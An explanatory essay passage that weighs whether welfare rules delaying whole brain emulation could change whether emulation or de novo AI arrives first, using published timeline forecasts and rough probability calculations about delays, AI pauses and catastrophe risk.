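Suppose emulation would arrive in year *E* without welfare rules, de novo AI would arrive in year *A*, and the rules would delay emulation by *D* years. The rules change which arrives first only if *A* falls after *E* but before *E* + *D*. Otherwise, they delay emulation without changing the order.

For example, if emulation would arrive in 2036 and de novo AI a year later, an eight-month delay would still leave emulation first by four months, but an 8.8-year delay would put it almost eight years behind. If de novo AI would arrive in 2030 or 2060, neither delay would change the order.

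80,000 Hours applies much the same test to efforts to speed up emulation. It considers this work potentially very valuable for someone who is pessimistic about the risks from other AI, provided the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. Delay from welfare rules matters under the same conditions, so someone who thinks faster research couldn't change which comes first should also think that a modest delay couldn't.

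### When each technology might arrive

| Forecast from 2026 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | Fruit fly or larval fish emulation | In 3 to 8 years |
| Schons | Mouse emulation | 2030s |
| Schons | Human emulation | By the late 2040s |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Likely 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
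| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

Schons calls his dates optimistic. They depend on success with a small brain first, then on about $1 billion in funding for the mouse and tens of billions for the first human. He thinks the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts it would speed up the whole programme as much, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve slow work on tissue.

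The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives similar dates, with human emulation a few decades away, but it isn't an independent estimate because it describes the report that Schons led. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives an older, less hopeful forecast, Anders Sandberg's median date of 2064, and notes that researchers tend to expect other AI first.

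The first human emulation might also be of little practical use. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that most current models keep the strengths of connections between neurons fixed. An emulation built this way could respond to events over seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories. To fix this, scientists would need to know how connections change over hours and days, which is hard to observe because the most detailed imaging methods destroy the brain. An emulation that could do months of safety research would therefore probably arrive later than the dates in the table.

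Forecasts for advanced AI differ by more than 20 years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They estimate that AI's own contribution has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this at under 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model. Their new forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows development and depends heavily on METR's figures for one company.

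The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. It defined artificial general intelligence as an AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

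The panel's dates are probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. For example, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would manage, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a model that managed tasks of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. But progress on software tasks doesn't show how soon AI will do every kind of office work, so the panel could still be right about when that will happen.

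### How likely is a change in the order?

A rough calculation from the panel's figures uses a hypothetical 20-year programme that would produce a human emulation in 2048 without welfare rules. If it needs twice as many approvals as the ten-year programmes, light oversight would delay it by 1.3 years and strict oversight by 17.6 years.

Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by their later figures gives about a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Between 2039 and 2050, the chance grows by about 1.8 percentage points a year. The chance that it arrives is therefore about 2 percent during the 1.3 years after 2048 and about 24 percent during the 17.6 years after 2048.

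If the panel's dates are right, light oversight would probably not change whether emulation or de novo AI comes first, but strict oversight would be a serious obstacle for anyone who wants emulation first. On Lifland and colleagues' dates, de novo AI arrives about two decades before emulation, with or without welfare rules. Someone who thought the panel's dates had a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise agreed with Lifland and colleagues, would put the chance that welfare rules change the order at about 0.2 percent for light oversight and 2.4 percent for strict oversight.

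These percentages are no more reliable than the 2048 date, which is optimistic. The disagreement over the AI forecast matters most, because changing that forecast can reduce the risk from 24 percent to almost nothing. No plausible change in the hours spent on forms would make a noticeable difference.

### The case that emulation is too far behind

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds essentially no overlap between the likely dates for emulation and for human-level AI. It predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on emulation, and they could not quickly spend a sudden billion dollars, because new laboratories take years to build and staff.

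Scanning one human brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. If a team is still waiting for microscopes when its approval arrives, the wait for approval adds no delay, and *o* in the formula is 100 percent.

According to the essay, emulations probably wouldn't help much even once they existed. Each would need roughly 20,000 of the H100 chips that companies use for AI, which would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, and could run at most about five times faster than a living brain. Salamon's imagined developer lost a thousand years of thinking to a one-year delay. At five times the speed of a living brain, the same delay would lose only five years for each copy, and the developer could afford few copies.

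Better chips and simpler models could change these figures. According to one published estimate cited in the essay, matching the brain's abilities would take about a thousandth of the computing power needed to simulate its biology. But an emulation simplified that far might lose the human values and judgement that made people want it.

### The case that a short delay could be decisive

People who want emulation early can accept most of this and still worry about a delay of months if they think the race might be close and the result would matter a great deal. They can think this without believing that emulation will probably come first.

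Progress in AI could also slow down. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the race to advanced AI as "this decade or bust". If advanced AI did not arrive this decade, emulation would have much longer to catch up, and a delay that had looked harmless could start to matter.

A global pause in AI development would also give emulation more time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers a world where human-level AI exists, governments have stopped anyone from building something more powerful, and AI helps scientists finish an emulation before the pause collapses. The essay estimates that the work would still take about a year, because neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature and scientists would have to scan and test at least one mouse before risking a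 human brain.

Suppose the work takes exactly 12 months, and the pause has a constant risk of collapsing and lasts 12 months on average. The essay uses these numbers because they make a small change in timing matter most. The pause then has a 37 percent chance of lasting until the emulation is ready. With the light-oversight values in the formula, the work takes 15.3 months and the chance falls to 28 percent. With the strict values, the work takes 6.8 years and the chance is about 0.1 percent.

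A loss of nine percentage points from light oversight is large, but it matters only in an unlikely scenario. The essay gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if so, a 10 percent chance that politics would allow a pause. It assumes that getting emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three figures by the nine-point loss shows that light oversight would raise the risk of catastrophe by about one in 11,000.

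Some people will consider that negligible. Others will point out that if the catastrophe killed everyone, one in 11,000 would mean about 700,000 expected deaths. Every number in the calculation is a guess, and it leaves out any suffering the rules would prevent, because the essay sets aside whether emulations have moral status. A government in that position could also avoid most of the delay by deciding applications in days instead of months.

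The calculation also assumes that faster emulation research is good for safety. It may not be, because partial results could help other kinds of AI arrive first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but that solving only 5 to 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad, and that most research programmes never finish what they set out to do.

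The effect may be small in either direction. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would make that AI arrive about a day sooner and shorten the later work on emulation by about nine days.
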